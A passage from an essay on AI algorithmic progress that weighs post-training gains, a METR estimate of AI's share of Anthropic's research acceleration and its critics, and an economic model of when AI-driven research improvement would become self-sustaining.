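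The formula fits the 19 scores closely ($R^2$ is 0.90), and the choice of text makes little difference. Restricting the analysis to one company's models can change the figure more, but 52% stays within the error bars of every variation Ivanov tried. However, nineteen models is a small sample, and the release date reflects everything apart from loss that changed over those 18 months, including distillation from stronger models, benchmark tuning, and longer answers as well as better reinforcement learning.

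The share could be different for the leading closed models. Developers of open models can distil from better systems, which raises scores without lowering the base model's loss, but the most advanced company has no better system to distil from. On the other hand, OpenAI and Anthropic can spend much more on reinforcement learning. The estimate also leaves out the jump that came with the move to reasoning, because all 19 models were reasoning models.

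The share of progress made at a fixed loss seems to vary even within one company. At OpenAI, practically all of the gain from GPT-4o in May 2024 to o3 in April 2025 came at a fixed loss. That gain was 22 points in 11 months, several times Ivanov's figure of 6.9 a year. After February 2026 the share was presumably much lower. Ivanov is unsure whether his figure would hold under a limit on loss, since companies would then put all their effort into post-training and might either find more gains there than they have so far or run out of them.

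### AI's part in the research

AI may now also be speeding up the search for better algorithms, a possibility that none of the older views of AI progress had to take seriously. In a November 2026 report on Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's AI research had accelerated over the previous year and that AI was responsible for 80% of the acceleration.

Karthik Tadepalli thinks that this gives AI too much credit. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), he uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

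$$(\text{research labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{research compute})^{0.45}$$

Labour here includes work by AI, and research compute is what the company uses for experiments. If AI doubles the labour and nothing else changes, progress becomes $2^{0.55}$, or about 1.46, times as fast. The speed of progress doubles only if the company also doubles its research compute. A company whose researchers have twice as many ideas to test has a strong reason to give them more chips, and Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half when those chips are counted.

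The remaining credit is hard to assign. If Anthropic bought the chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, then AI arguably caused that part of the acceleration too. But the chips would still have been necessary, and a company that couldn't get them would have sped up less.

AI deserves even less credit if Anthropic was simply late to adopt reinforcement learning, as nostalgebraist suspects. The shape of the acceleration is also uncertain. On METR's trend line, Anthropic's models gain about 29 points a year on the company's own index, but dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the data and found that it also fits a one-off jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. The jump would coincide with Mythos, a new and larger family of models. METR had already rejected a jump with no change of slope, but dprkay's version keeps some acceleration and attributes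 only part of the rise to model size. dprkay had to guess which model each of METR's anonymous data points represents.

Tom Davidson accepts more of METR's account in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026). He notes that extra labour seems to have made research about twice as fast without being held back by a shortage of experiments, which is evidence against the strictest claims about that bottleneck. The shortage could still appear later. He also thinks that some of the faster progress came from reinforcement learning having made improvements easier to find. Since progress did become faster, he argues, anyone who gives AI's labour less of the credit has to give more to these easier improvements.

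Smaller tests suggest a more limited role for AI agents. The agents in the NanoGPT speedrun and Prime Intellect's trial were good at combining and tuning known methods, but contributed little that was new. This is compatible with METR's findings at Anthropic, because the agents METR assessed were several months newer and tuning is a large part of ordinary research.

### The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

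AI can speed up research without setting off a process that keeps accelerating. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, from September 2026, explains the difference. In its basic model, algorithmic efficiency ($A$) affects its own growth through two loops. In the first, existing algorithms affect how easy the next improvement is to find, and usually make it harder, because researchers find the easy ones first. In the second, better algorithms increase AI capability ($C$), and more capable AI helps to find further improvements.

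The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. Progress accelerates by itself, with human labour and training compute held constant, if

$$\varepsilon_{\dot A, A} + \varepsilon_{\dot A, C}\,\varepsilon_{C, A} > 1$$

Here $\dot A$ is the rate at which efficiency improves. The first term is the direct effect of existing algorithms on new ones. The second is the feedback loop through AI, which equals the effect of algorithms on capability multiplied by the effect of capability on research.

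Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first term is 0.4, a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.5%, and a 1% gain in capability raises research output by 0.8%. The total is then 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8. When efficiency is 10% higher, the yearly improvement is only about 8% larger, so the improvement shrinks as a percentage of existing efficiency. AI helps, but growth still slows unless somebody adds researchers or chips. If the effect of capability on research were 1.4, the total would be 1.1 and growth would speed up on its own.

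In older industries, the first term alone is well below 1, so they need ever more researchers to keep growing at the same rate. The outcome for AI therefore depends on the second loop. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that AI progress would keep accelerating on its own if each extra ECI point made AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest the real figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared.

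The gap between 9% and 15% per point is wider than it looks because the percentages compound. At 14 points a year, 9% makes research about 3.3 times as productive after one year, while 15% would make it about 7 times as productive. But the 9% is a rough average, and there is ample evidence that the figure has been rising. The model's authors do not rule out that it will soon pass the threshold.

They also list reasons the loop might stay weak. AI might learn to do most of the research but still lack the judgement to choose good experiments, which would leave people as the bottleneck. There might be too few chips to run the experiments. If the most valuable algorithms are scale-dependent, they might stop appearing once training runs stop growing. AI might also improve much more at narrow optimisation, such as making training programs faster, than at anything else.

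The sevenfold change of slope in OpenAI's loss record, the company's most detailed public measurement of what its research produces, is weak evidence that the loop is operating. The model's threshold is in ECI points, and the ECI shows no break in 2026. The threshold also assumes constant inputs, but OpenAI was adding chips and, if gw is right, using up old research. In his post, Pachocki puts the large contribution from AI in the future, writing that an avalanche of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

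*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* asks companies to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency grows, how they divide research spending among people, data and compute, and what share of technical advances AI produces. OpenAI's chart partly provides the first of these. If each model's training compute were listed beside its loss, outsiders could calculate how much of the fall in loss in 2026 came from better methods, and then look for AI's contribution to those methods.
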